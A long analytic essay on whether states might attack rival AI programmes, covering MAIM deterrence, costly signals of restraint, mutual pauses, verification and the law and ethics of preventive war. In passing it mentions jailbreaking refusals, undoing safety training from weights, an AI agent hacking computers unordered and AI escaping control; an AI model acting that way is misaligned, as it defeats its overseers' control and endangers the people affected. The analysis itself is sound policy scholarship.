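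An escalation ladder would probably help if the early steps were cyberattacks that killed nobody, but it has no obvious stopping point. If hacking failed, the attacker would have to give up or do something more violent, and a government that believed its survival was at stake would find it hard to give up. The victim could also mistake a small attack for the start of a large one. These dangers would be greatest during a war over Taiwan, when both sides would already be attacking each other's computers.

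In the IAPS essay, Delaney gives his personal estimates for the three conditions under which Chinese sabotage would stop an American project. He puts the chance that China would expect to be left almost powerless at about 70%. If so, he gives a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months and, if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. He multiplies the three to get about 25%, which he presents as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. By his own definitions, however, that delay requires only the first two conditions, so its chance is 42%. The 25% is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also backs down. In the other 17% of cases, China would have done serious damage to a nuclear power that refused to back down, which is the outcome that most worries MAIM's critics.

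### Should data centres stay exposed?

Supporters of MAIM want AI projects to remain open to attack, because a project that nobody can stop is the most frightening kind. According to IAPS, anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should favour remote data centres and oppose the highest level of computer security, so that rivals can see what is going on and can use hacking rather than missiles.

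Mazarr would instead hide, disperse and defend the American AI industry until a rival could no longer hope to disable it. He would also prepare society for cyberattacks, engineered diseases and other harm from AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over either winning the race or slowing it down.

The practical case for resilience is strong. The strikes in the Gulf showed how exposed commercial data centres are, and the same defences would help against terrorists and criminals. Few governments would choose to leave their most valuable industry open to foreign hackers anyway. The danger comes before the defences are finished. A laggard that can disrupt the leader's programme today, but expects to lose that ability in two years, faces the kind of power shift that makes preventive attack attractive.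 Slow, visible improvements would be less alarming than a sudden move into bunkers, especially if the leader protected ordinary cloud services first.

### American talk of striking Chinese data centres

Most writing about MAIM assumes that China would attack an American project. In August 2026 a study from CNAS, the Washington think tank, raised the possibility that the United States would act against a Chinese AGI project. Its summary and recommendations do not mention military strikes, but propose an exercise in deciding whether to intervene against such a project, better ways to track the inputs to AGI, and diplomatic channels with China to discuss AGI.

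The South China Morning Post reported stronger language from Jacob Stokes, the study's lead author and a former White House official, who wrote that the United States should consider extreme measures if China made a surprise breakthrough. These included strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI system, possibly before the system was finished. Stokes also said at an online event that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action, according to the newspaper as quoted by ludditus in *Quick Luddite Notes*.

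In response, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warned that the global digital order would collapse if any country's supercomputers or power grids could be labelled a strategic threat. It also cited the think tank's connections with American officials as a sign that such ideas could become policy. The commentary was not a Chinese government statement. It acknowledged that Stokes had warned of severe tensions and military escalation, but said little about the conditions he attached.

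Stokes was discussing plans for an unlikely emergency, and armed forces plan for many things that they never do. He was also right to ask about intelligence. Before any attack, the United States would have to know that a Chinese system was close to AGI, which computers it was running on, and whether copies existed elsewhere. Some of those computers might be in a third country. Public talk of strikes gives China a reason to hide and scatter its data centres, which would make this intelligence harder to gather.

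The exercise could still be useful, and it might well weaken the case for force. In the 1960s, Robert Johnson's State Department studies weakened the case for attacking China's nuclear programme, partly by estimating how little time an attack would gain. An exercise on AI would also have to estimate the time gained, which may well be a matter of months.

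## Can a leader convince rivals that it will not use its lead against them?

A laggard has less reason to attack a leader's AI programme if it expects the leader to leave it alone after winning the race. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could encourage that belief. In the strategy they call restraint, it would keep its lead but choose not to threaten its rivals' survival, even if AI made that easy. They think this would serve American interests, because even a war that the United States won would be very damaging to it. Similarly, during the Cold War, the United States at times designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance with the Soviet Union stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

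### Why the promise is hard to believe

A promise made today would have to bind a far stronger state later, which is an extreme form of the commitment problem. A fine or trade penalty that would hurt the United States now might be trivial after AI had multiplied its wealth. Past good behaviour is also weak evidence, because other countries could punish bad behaviour at the time. For example, American restraint towards the Soviet Union after 1945 shows little about what the United States would do if an attack carried no risk.

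The people who made the promise may also be replaced or change their minds. A president who sincerely makes it can still lose the next election. Officials who never wanted to dominate other countries might start to want to once they could. No government has ever held such power, so rivals would have no record to judge by and might assume the worst.

### Four kinds of costly signal

A government gives up nothing by offering private assurances, so an aggressive one would offer them as readily as a benign one. Patell and Guest therefore look at four kinds of costly signal, using a classification from the political scientist Kai Quek.

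Tying hands means adding penalties for breaking a promise. The president could publicly vow to respect other countries' sovereignty, and Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike. Breaking the vow would then mean defying Congress as well as losing the trust of allies and voters. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it, and a dominant state might not care what other countries thought. The law would also need careful drafting, because a disarming attack carried out by AI might involve no troops and be over in a day. A 2014 Senate bill covered only combat operations involving members of the armed forces that lasted more than a week or that the president expected to last that long.

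A sunk cost is one that the state pays now and cannot recover. The usual example is a state mobilising troops to show that it will fight. To show restraint, the United States could pay researchers to make its AI systems reliably respect other countries' sovereignty. This would be a weak signal, because developers want reliable systems anyway.

Instalment costs are costs a state must pay later, whatever it does in the meantime. In Quek's example of a nuclear base in an allied country, construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an instalment cost.

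A reducible cost is one that a state pays at the start but can partly recover by acting as promised. Quek's example is bomb shelters, which cost money now but reduce losses in a war, so building them shows a willingness to fight. A state that wants to show restraint instead needs a cost that it recovers by not attacking. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

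The United States might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to do so while attacking its rival, which would be harder than attacking the rival alone. The size of the deposit is a bigger problem. The United States has roughly six times as much AI computing power as China, so if it kept half its chips abroad and lost that half, it would still have three times as much as China.

### Why an aggressive leader would imitate a benign one

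Suppose a rival does not know whether the leader is benign or aggressive, and will attack unless the leader opens its secret weapons programmes to wider oversight by its own legislature. A benign leader would lose 10 from the reduced secrecy, while an aggressive leader would lose 50 because it has more to hide. Either would lose 20 from a preventive war.

Suppose dominating the rival is worth 20 to the aggressive leader. Accepting oversight and dominating the rival anyway is worth 20 − 50 = −30, which is worse than war at −20, so the aggressive leader refuses oversight. The benign leader accepts, because it loses 10 under oversight and 20 in a war. The rival can then trust any leader that accepts.

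Now suppose that dominance is worth 100. The aggressive leader can imitate the benign one by accepting oversight, which leaves it with 100 − 50 = 50, far more than it would get from war. Both types therefore accept oversight, and the rival cannot tell them apart. To deter the aggressive leader from accepting, oversight would have to reduce its payoff by more than 120. If the benign leader still lost a fifth as much, it would lose at least 24 and would rather fight. If dominance were worth 1,000, oversight would have to reduce the aggressive leader's payoff by at least 51 times as much as the benign leader's, and it is hard to think of a real policy that would do this.

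Sunk and instalment costs look even less promising in Patell and Guest's own model, where both kinds of leader bear the same costs. The aggressive leader gains more by avoiding a preventive war, so it is always willing to bear at least as much as the benign one.

Tying hands and reducible costs are more promising because only a leader that breaks its promise bears the full penalty. In the example, a penalty of more than 100 would make even an aggressive leader keep its word. The rival still would not know which kind of leader it faced, but it would be safe either way. However, the penalty has to exceed what the leader would gain by breaking its promise, and an aggressive government may value lasting dominance over the world more than anything it could be made to give up.

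### Removing the option of attack

A foreclosure guarantee would make it impossible or nearly impossible for the leader to use its advantage against rivals. Developers might build AI systems that lacked the abilities needed for dominance, or that refused to use them no matter who gave the order. They could begin by writing respect for sovereignty into a model's specification, the document that describes how the model should behave. If the refusal were completely reliable, it would no longer matter how much the leader could gain from dominance.

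Developers can't yet make refusals that reliable. Users often get models to do things that developers trained them to refuse, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo the training. Removing dangerous abilities is also difficult, because much of the knowledge that helps a model design medicines also helps it design weapons. Even a model that never worked on weapons might make a discovery that people later turn into a weapon.

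The guarantee would also have to hold for the next generation of AI, so each model would have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same limits. Patell and Guest warn that this could itself be dangerous, because developers need to be able to correct a model's aims, and the same technique could make badly chosen aims permanent.

A leader could also limit its weapons rather than its AI. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons that can be used only against an attacker. Governments already fit nuclear weapons with locks that prevent unauthorised use, but these restrain individual officers, not the government. An active shield would have to recognise an attack. Its owner could feed it false evidence of one in order to strike first, and an enemy could hide a real one from it. A missile that disabled itself on entering a rival's airspace would be harder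 to fool because it would only need to detect its own location. However, it would be useless for retaliation, so few governments would accept such a limit on the weapons they rely on for deterrence.

### How much reassurance is enough?

A rival that is certain it will be dominated needs a nearly perfect guarantee, but Patell and Guest expect real rivals to be much less certain. Suppose a rival would lose 20 from a preventive war and 100 from being dominated. It should attack only if it thinks domination is more than 20% likely.

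Suppose a rival will attack if it sees more than a 20% chance that the United States will gain lasting dominance through AI and use it to threaten the rival's survival. The rival sees a 50% chance that AI can bring such dominance, a 60% chance that the United States will get it if so, and an 80% chance that the United States would then use it this way. The product is 24%, so the rival attacks. If American signals cut the last figure to 60%, the product falls to 18% and the rival waits. A rival that was certain of the first two points would wait only if the last figure fell to 20%.

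Changes of government can push the risk past the same threshold. Suppose the rival is certain that the United States will get a decisive advantage, trusts the present president completely, and sees a 15% chance that each new president will be aggressive. It could tolerate one change of president before the advantage arrived, but not two, because the chance that at least one of them would be aggressive is about 28%. A penalty larger than the prize would restrain a new president too, unless that president valued the prize more highly.

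The threshold is higher when war would be worse. If the rival expected to lose 80 in a nuclear war, it would attack only if it thought domination was more than 80% likely. Fear of nuclear war is therefore probably the main restraint on rivals now, and costly signals have to add only a little to it. Reassurance may also only have to be temporary, since a rival that expects to catch up within a few years needs to feel safe only until then.

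A signal can also frighten the rival it is meant to reassure. If Congress passed a law on weapons designed by AI, China might conclude that the United States was close to having some. In the example, a law that cut the last figure to 60% but raised the first from 50% to 70% would leave the total at about 25%, slightly worse than before.

Partial reassurance is probably enough today. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports on official Chinese views, experts in China don't expect the country to fall decisively behind at any particular moment. If AI progress changed their minds, the same reassurance would achieve much less.

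### Resilience, sharing and arms control

Frelinger and Mueller want to make AI less decisive, so that intentions matter less. Under their AGI Rideout strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. They were inspired by the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry with the Soviet Union. A country that can survive being overtaken has less reason to attack a rival that is catching up. But American resilience doesn't make China safer from American AI. For the strategy to reassure both sides, the United States would have to tolerate Chinese defences that make the American lead less useful.

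Mazarr would combine resilience with formal commitments by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. He thinks the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so he treats the commitments as a starting point for other measures. The American commitment would be hard to reconcile with CNAS's proposal that the United States rehearse intervening against a Chinese AGI project.

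In his chapter of the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller also considers rewards for keeping the peace, such as agreements to share technology. In the earlier example, if sharing were worth 10 to the rival as long as nobody dominated it, the rival would tolerate about a 27% chance of domination instead of 20%. The leader could hand over the benefits gradually, perhaps as new medicines or access to its AI models, and the rival could see whether they arrived. But the leader could stop at any time, and sharing the models themselves would shrink its lead. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, President Trump has made clear he doesn't want to share the American lead with China.

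In the same RAND volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that ordinary arms control would not work for AI. Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and facilities that outsiders can observe. AI's military and civilian uses are closely mixed and often identical, so inspectors would need access to a country's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this situation a "dead zone" for arms control.

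One proposal is to make military AI recognisable instead of limiting AI as a whole. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would require military systems to carry verifiable watermarks, run on distinct hardware or follow particular safety rules. Companies would join because governments might pay more for compliant products, help pay for compliance and shut other suppliers out of valuable markets.

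This could make ordinary military AI easier to monitor, but it would help much less with the system most likely to bring lasting dominance. That system might be a general research model at a civilian company, with no military label until a government decided to use it.

### A mutual pause

A pause would keep the leader from gaining a decisive advantage, at least for a time. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a pause can serve each state's interest, contrary to the usual objection that no state would agree to one because whoever stopped would let the other win. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe.

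In the model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that wins while pausing faces no such risk. "Pausing" here means slow, careful development, because one state eventually wins even when both pause.

The choice depends on four variables. The first is the capability gap between the states. The second is the winner's advantage, W, which ranges from 0 to 1; the loser of a safe race gets 1 − W. The third is the harm, C, that both states suffer if control is lost, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. The fourth is σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is high, a small lead or a burst of speed has less effect on who wins.

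Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, worth 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses raises its chance to about 82%. If C is 1, racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15), or about 0.57, so the state races. If C is 3, racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.45), or about 0.33, and pausing is better.

The formulas in the paper's appendix give the following thresholds for two equally capable states.

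| Assumptions | Pausing is better if the rival pauses | Pausing is better even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, σ = 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7), σ = 0.1 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| Winner takes everything, σ = 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |

Both states race below the lower threshold and pause above the higher one without needing an agreement. Between the two thresholds, each wants to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races, so the outcome depends on trust.

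An unequal race can turn out differently. If the leader would win 95% of the time when both pause, then with W at 1 and σ at 0.1 it pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 5% to about 19% by racing alone, and it will unless C is above about 3.9. Neither state can attack in the model, but a real leader in this position might be tempted to, because it would see a less careful rival trying to overtake it.

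In Tan's model, a worse disaster does not slow the race, because a state cannot make the disaster less likely by waiting. Roussel and colleagues reach a different result because in their model a careful state still has some chance of winning, and the race ends when one state wins. They acknowledge that in reality the loser might carry on and build its own superintelligence, which would weaken the case for pausing.

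They also argue that governments increasingly believe that losing control of AI would be harmful, citing open letters, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes. Most of this evidence comes from Western countries, so it is weak evidence of what China's leaders believe. They cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety too, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The model leaves out verification, which matters most between the two thresholds, where each state needs to know that the other has really paused. A leader asked to stop or admit inspectors first would face the same dispute about the order of steps that divided the United States and the Soviet Union over the Baruch Plan.

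### What rivals could check

Each approach would require a rival to check something different.

| Approach | What the rival would have to check | How feasible that is |
|---|---|---|
| Public vow or new law | Whether a future government will honour it | Anyone can read the law, but nobody can check the future |
| Chips kept abroad | How many there are, and how many remain at home | The host can count its own chips, but not those elsewhere |
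| Foreclosure guarantee | What every advanced AI system can and will do, and that none is hidden | Not possible with current methods |
| AGI Rideout | Mainly whether its own defences work | Possible without the leader's help |
| Recognisable military AI | That armed forces are not using unmarked systems | Would probably require access to civilian companies |
| Shared benefits | Whether they arrive | Easy |
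| Mutual pause | That nobody is secretly developing superintelligence | Large data centres are visible, but their work is not |

A pause and a foreclosure guarantee both depend on ruling out secret projects, which would probably require tracking most of a country's AI chips. Engineers have proposed building devices into chips to limit how owners can use them, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology may take several years to develop.

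The United States and China have no inspection agreement for AI. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's State Council calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American title doesn't limit the talks to superintelligence. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but kept using its own.

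According to the Greek technology site InfoCom (2026), the announcement did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country without anyone ordering it to. Kyle Chan expects the channel to cover accidents that cause serious harm, such as an unintended cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

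The next exchange was due in November. On 11 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the United States had established the dialogue and that the two countries were setting up the channel (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. In the reported remarks, he did not say whether the November exchange had taken place.

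An incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not commit the United States to any limit on how it used a decisive lead. The talks might contribute more over time, because each new American government could use them to renew its assurances and find out whether China believed those assurances. Shared testing methods could also help inspectors later, if the two countries ever agreed to admit them.

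Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the United States and China can currently support. If he is right, neither a verified pause nor a foreclosure guarantee is likely soon. The United States could still take some steps alone, such as strengthening congressional oversight or keeping chips abroad, but it would have to do so while tightening export controls to hold China back.

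## Would such an attack be lawful or justified?

An attack on a rival's AI programme would almost certainly be illegal unless the rival had attacked someone or was about to. Philosophers who have written about preventive war disagree about whether it could still be morally justified.

The differences show in a hard case where a state has threatened nobody, but in six months will have a technology that leaves every other country defenceless against it. A rival can destroy the programme today but not later.

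### The Caroline test

Lawyers still judge attacks on an enemy who has not yet struck by a test that arose from a British raid in December 1837. Rebels against British rule in Canada held Navy Island, in the Niagara River, and an American steamer, the *Caroline*, carried supplies to them. British forces crossed into New York at night and set the ship on fire. One American died in the raid. In April 1841 the US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that the force it used was proportionate. Britain accepted the test and claimed to have met it.

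The raid is an awkward precedent, because the rebels were already firing on British territory. According to *The Merits of the Case*, a chapter by the legal scholar Craig Forcese, people at the time disagreed, often along national lines, about who was right, and one later historian thought the raid hardly met Webster's test. Read literally, the test would also rule out almost any planned attack, since planning takes deliberation.

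### The UN Charter and the raid of 1981

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat or use of force against another state, with two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and under Article 51 states keep their right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers take those words literally. The United States and many other governments think an older customary right to act against an imminent attack survived the Charter.

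The UN Charter's ban on force doesn't cover economic measures such as export controls. Most lawyers think a cyberattack breaches the ban if it causes the kind of physical damage a bomb would, as Stuxnet did to Iran's centrifuges. They are less sure about a cyberattack that only corrupts files.

The UN Security Council condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's nuclear reactor as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter in *Resolution 487* (1981), adopted twelve days after the raid. All 15 members voted for it, including the United States. The Council also recognised every state's right to develop nuclear and other technology for peaceful purposes and considered Iraq entitled to redress, but it did not penalise Israel.

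In its explanation, quoted in Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026), the US government said that a state's military capacity to injure or even destroy another "cannot itself be considered a sufficient basis for the defensive use of force". In 1996 the International Court of Justice likewise declined to treat the mere possession of nuclear weapons as an unlawful threat. By that standard, the rival in the hard case has done nothing that would permit an attack.

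### The 2002 strategy and the UN panel's answer

George W. Bush's administration tried to loosen the rule in September 2002, six months before it invaded Iraq. The White House's *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, a chapter of that year's National Security Strategy, noted that lawyers had usually looked for a visible sign of attack, such as an army mobilising. It argued that terrorists and "rogue states" with weapons of mass destruction might give no such sign, so the United States had to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" and act even if it did not know when or where the enemy would attack. O'Hanlon and Rice (2002) noted that this broadened "preemption" to include preventive war. They were right, since a danger with no known date is not imminent in the ordinary sense.

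In 2004, a United Nations panel of senior international figures accepted that a state may act alone against an imminent attack, but not against a more distant threat. It said a government with good evidence of a distant threat should take it to the Security Council, which can authorise preventive force. If the Council refused, the panel reasoned, there would still be time for negotiation, deterrence and containment. The panel worried mainly about the precedent, writing that "allowing one to so act is to allow all". It also proposed five tests for the Council to apply: a serious threat, a proper purpose, last resort, the minimum necessary force, and a reasonable chance of success without making matters worse.

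The panel's reasoning works better for slow dangers than for sudden ones. In the hard case, only six months remain before deterrence may stop working. The Security Council also could not authorise force against either country in a race between the United States and China, because each could veto the resolution. The panel saw no practical way to take the veto from the countries that have it.

### Imminence as the last chance to act

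Some lawyers would judge imminence by whether the defender is about to lose its chance to stop an attack, instead of by how soon the attack will come. In *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D'Alessandra, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, the test is whether the defender has reached a "last window of opportunity" to avert the threat. This is sensible in some cases. If a state knows that its enemy has decided to attack in March, and that the enemy's weapons will be out of reach after January, it would lose the chance to strike those weapons by waiting until March.

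In that example, the enemy has decided to attack, but wider versions of the argument don't require such a decision. In a footnote to the U.S. State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), the department's legal adviser argues that the last effective chance to defend against an Iranian nuclear attack would come before Iran had a nuclear weapon. This reasoning would allow a state to use force to stop another from gaining a capability, on the assumption that the other state would later use it. The statement also cites principles that the lawyer Daniel Bethlehem published in 2012, but he wrote them to address attacks by armed groups such as terrorists, which are usually harder to deter than states.

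Most lawyers reject the wider version because it would permit almost any preventive war. Nearly every rising power passes a point after which its rivals can no longer stop it. In an AI race, both sides might claim a last chance to attack at the same time, the laggard because its missiles were about to become useless and the leader because its monopoly was about to end. If both had a right to attack, the law would no longer distinguish the aggressor from the defender.

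### The dispute over Iran

Israel used the last-chance argument to justify its attack on Iran in June 2025. Its deputy attorney-general, Gilad Noam, presented the argument to the Security Council, according to The Jerusalem Post. The Israel Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Operation "Rising Lion"* (2025) added that Israel was already in an armed conflict with Iran and so needed no new justification.

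Lawyers disagreed about whether Israel's 2025 attack on Iran was lawful. Geoffrey Corn and Orde Kittrie argued that it was in an analysis for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. Adil Haque, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025), found no Iranian armed attack under way or about to occur. Federica D'Alessandra said in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran* that the claim that Israel had a last chance to act depended on whether Iran was actively assembling a weapon at the time. Israel has not published the intelligence that might settle that question, and American agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a bomb.

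Fewer lawyers defended the attack of February 2026. The Israeli scholars Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen had accepted the 2025 attack as part of a continuing war against Iran and its armed allies. In Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), they found the 2026 attack harder to justify, because ceasefires had greatly reduced the fighting and the earlier bombing had set back the nuclear programme. Israel's own foreign ministry had claimed, in a paper reprinted in *JUSTICE*, that the 2025 operation had neutralised the threat for the time being.

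In 2026 the US government argued that it was continuing a conflict that had begun by June 2025 at the latest, rather than relying on imminence. Just Security replied that President Trump had declared the June war officially over, and that an existing conflict doesn't make the next attack lawful. Russia was already in conflict with Ukraine before its full invasion in 2022, and hardly anyone thinks that made the invasion legal. The objection is convincing, and it matters for AI too, because a government could otherwise cite an old clash to justify bombing a rival's data centres.

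Secretary of State Marco Rubio briefly offered another reason, that Israel was going to attack anyway and Iran would then have retaliated against American forces. The legal scholar Eliav Lieblich, quoted by D'Alessandra, answered that a state can't claim to be pre-empting the response to an attack it is involved in.

Governments judged the operation less harshly than lawyers did. Canada and Australia supported it. Belgium's foreign minister said it broke the rules but was justified for global security, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said this was not the time to lecture allies. Spain and Italy rejected its legality, and China and Russia condemned it. Shany and Cohen see two old ideas returning. One is that an attack can be illegal but legitimate, as an independent international commission said of NATO's 1999 bombing over Kosovo. The other is a right of self-preservation, under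 which a state may do whatever its survival requires. They consider reviving that right highly problematic because any state could abuse it.

Self-preservation would fit the hard case better than any other legal argument, but the rival could make the same argument once it learned that an attack was coming. The reactions of 2026 are a poor guide to how governments would treat such an attack, because Iran had killed thousands of protesters that January and had called for Israel's destruction for decades. A country that had threatened nobody would get much more sympathy.

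### Walzer: does the rival have to intend harm?

The philosopher Michael Walzer thinks the Caroline test is too strict. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he defends Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which Israel had time to plan. He also rejects the argument that a state may fight merely to stop the balance of power from shifting. He allows a first strike when the enemy clearly intends harm, is actively preparing to do it, and would become much more dangerous if the defender waited.

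The hard case meets only Walzer's condition about waiting. The rival has shown no intention to injure anyone, and building a powerful technology is not the same as preparing an attack with it, so his standard forbids the strike. A public threat to use the technology for conquest would probably change that conclusion.

Walzer has not always applied the standard so strictly. In a 2002 article opposing an invasion of Iraq, he wrote more favourably of the 1981 raid, suggesting that an immediate attack could be the only reasonable response to a threat that was not imminent. But Saddam Hussein was openly hostile to Israel, so even this looser view doesn't extend to attacking a rival that has threatened nobody.

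### Luban: what if every state followed the rule?

In "Preventive War" (2004), the philosopher and lawyer David Luban judges a preventive attack by the rule that would permit it. A rule that lets one state attack a rival that may become dangerous also lets every state in a similar position do the same. Rivals would then have more reason to fear each other, and some would strike first because they expected to be attacked.

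Suppose ten pairs of rivals each go through a large shift in power, and only one of those shifts would lead to war if the declining state did not attack first. If the declining state attacked every time, there would be ten wars instead of one. Always attacking would do more good than harm only if the war it prevented would have been more than ten times as bad as the average preventive war.

Luban makes an exception for a state with a militaristic government, a violent ideology, a record of aggression and growing means to do harm. An attack by such a state may be likely enough to treat as imminent, even if it is some years away. The rival in the hard case has no such record, so the exception doesn't apply. But lasting domination of the whole world might well be more than ten times as bad as an ordinary war. If the technology really is decisive, Luban's reasoning therefore gives weaker grounds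 than Walzer's for condemning the attack. The same stakes, however, would make everyone quicker to attack on a false alarm.

### McMahan: who would the attack kill?

Jeff McMahan asks whether the people a preventive attack would kill are liable to defensive force. He holds that someone is liable only if they are morally responsible for a threat of wrongful harm. In "Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent" (2006), he points out that most soldiers in a country that has not yet attacked have done nothing to make themselves liable. Leaders already planning an unjust war can be liable, and he considers whether some soldiers might be too, because they have made themselves available to fight in one.

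In the hard case, nobody on the targeted side has planned an attack, so the engineers, guards and cleaners at a data centre still have their right not to be killed. An attacker could defend killing them only as the lesser evil, and would have to show that doing so prevented far greater harm. A cyberattack that destroyed only equipment would be much easier to justify, provided it didn't also shut down a hospital that used the same computers.

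The engineers might be liable for a different reason if they knew their AI could escape control and kill people in other countries. They would be imposing a serious risk on people who had not agreed to it. But engineers in the attacking country would be just as liable if they were doing equally dangerous work.

### Buchanan and Keohane: could an institution decide?

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane think preventive force can sometimes be justified, but don't trust a state to judge its own case. In "The Preventive Use of Force" (2004), they propose that a government wanting to attack first present its evidence to the Security Council. After an attack, an impartial body would examine what the attackers found and how they behaved. It could penalise a government whose claims proved false, and states that had blocked a justified attack would also be held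 accountable. If the Council failed to act, a coalition of democracies could decide under similar rules.

Their scheme doesn't rule out an attack in the hard case, since the rival's innocence so far is only part of the evidence. The difficulty is the review afterwards. Inspectors could establish whether the technology was nearly finished, much as they found no active nuclear weapons programme in Iraq after 2003, but not what the rival would have done with it. A state whose attack left it as the only owner of the technology could also ignore any penalty, which is the commitment problem again. The scheme would work better for threats from weaker countries than for a contest between the United States and China, and China would hardly accept a coalition of democracies as an impartial judge.

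### The premises that decide the verdict

Whether such an attack is morally justified depends most on whether a capability can count as a threat before its owner shows any intention to use it. Anyone who thinks it can't will reject the attack, however powerful the technology. Even if it can, the facts of the case must also support attacking.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that the rival will use its technology to kill 100 million people, and that an attack has a 50% chance of preventing this. The attack would save 10 million lives on average. If it also carried a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war that killed 200 million, it would kill 20 million on average. If the risk of nuclear war were only 2%, that figure would fall to 4 million, and someone who only counted lives would favour attacking. McMahan would still ask whether the difference was large enough to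 justify killing people who had done nothing wrong. The attacks on Iraq and Iran achieved at most a limited delay, which suggests that 50% is optimistic.

The hard case also assumes that the technology will work and leave others defenceless, which no real government could know. Luban's objection to a general rule becomes stronger as that doubt grows, because more of the wars fought under the rule would be mistakes.

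Whether an attack is justified also depends on what the attacker does with its own programme. An attack is a last resort only if the attacker has first tried to remove the danger peacefully, and in an AI race that would include offering to stop its own work under inspection if the rival did the same. If a state bombed its rival and then finished the same technology itself, everyone else would be as defenceless as before.
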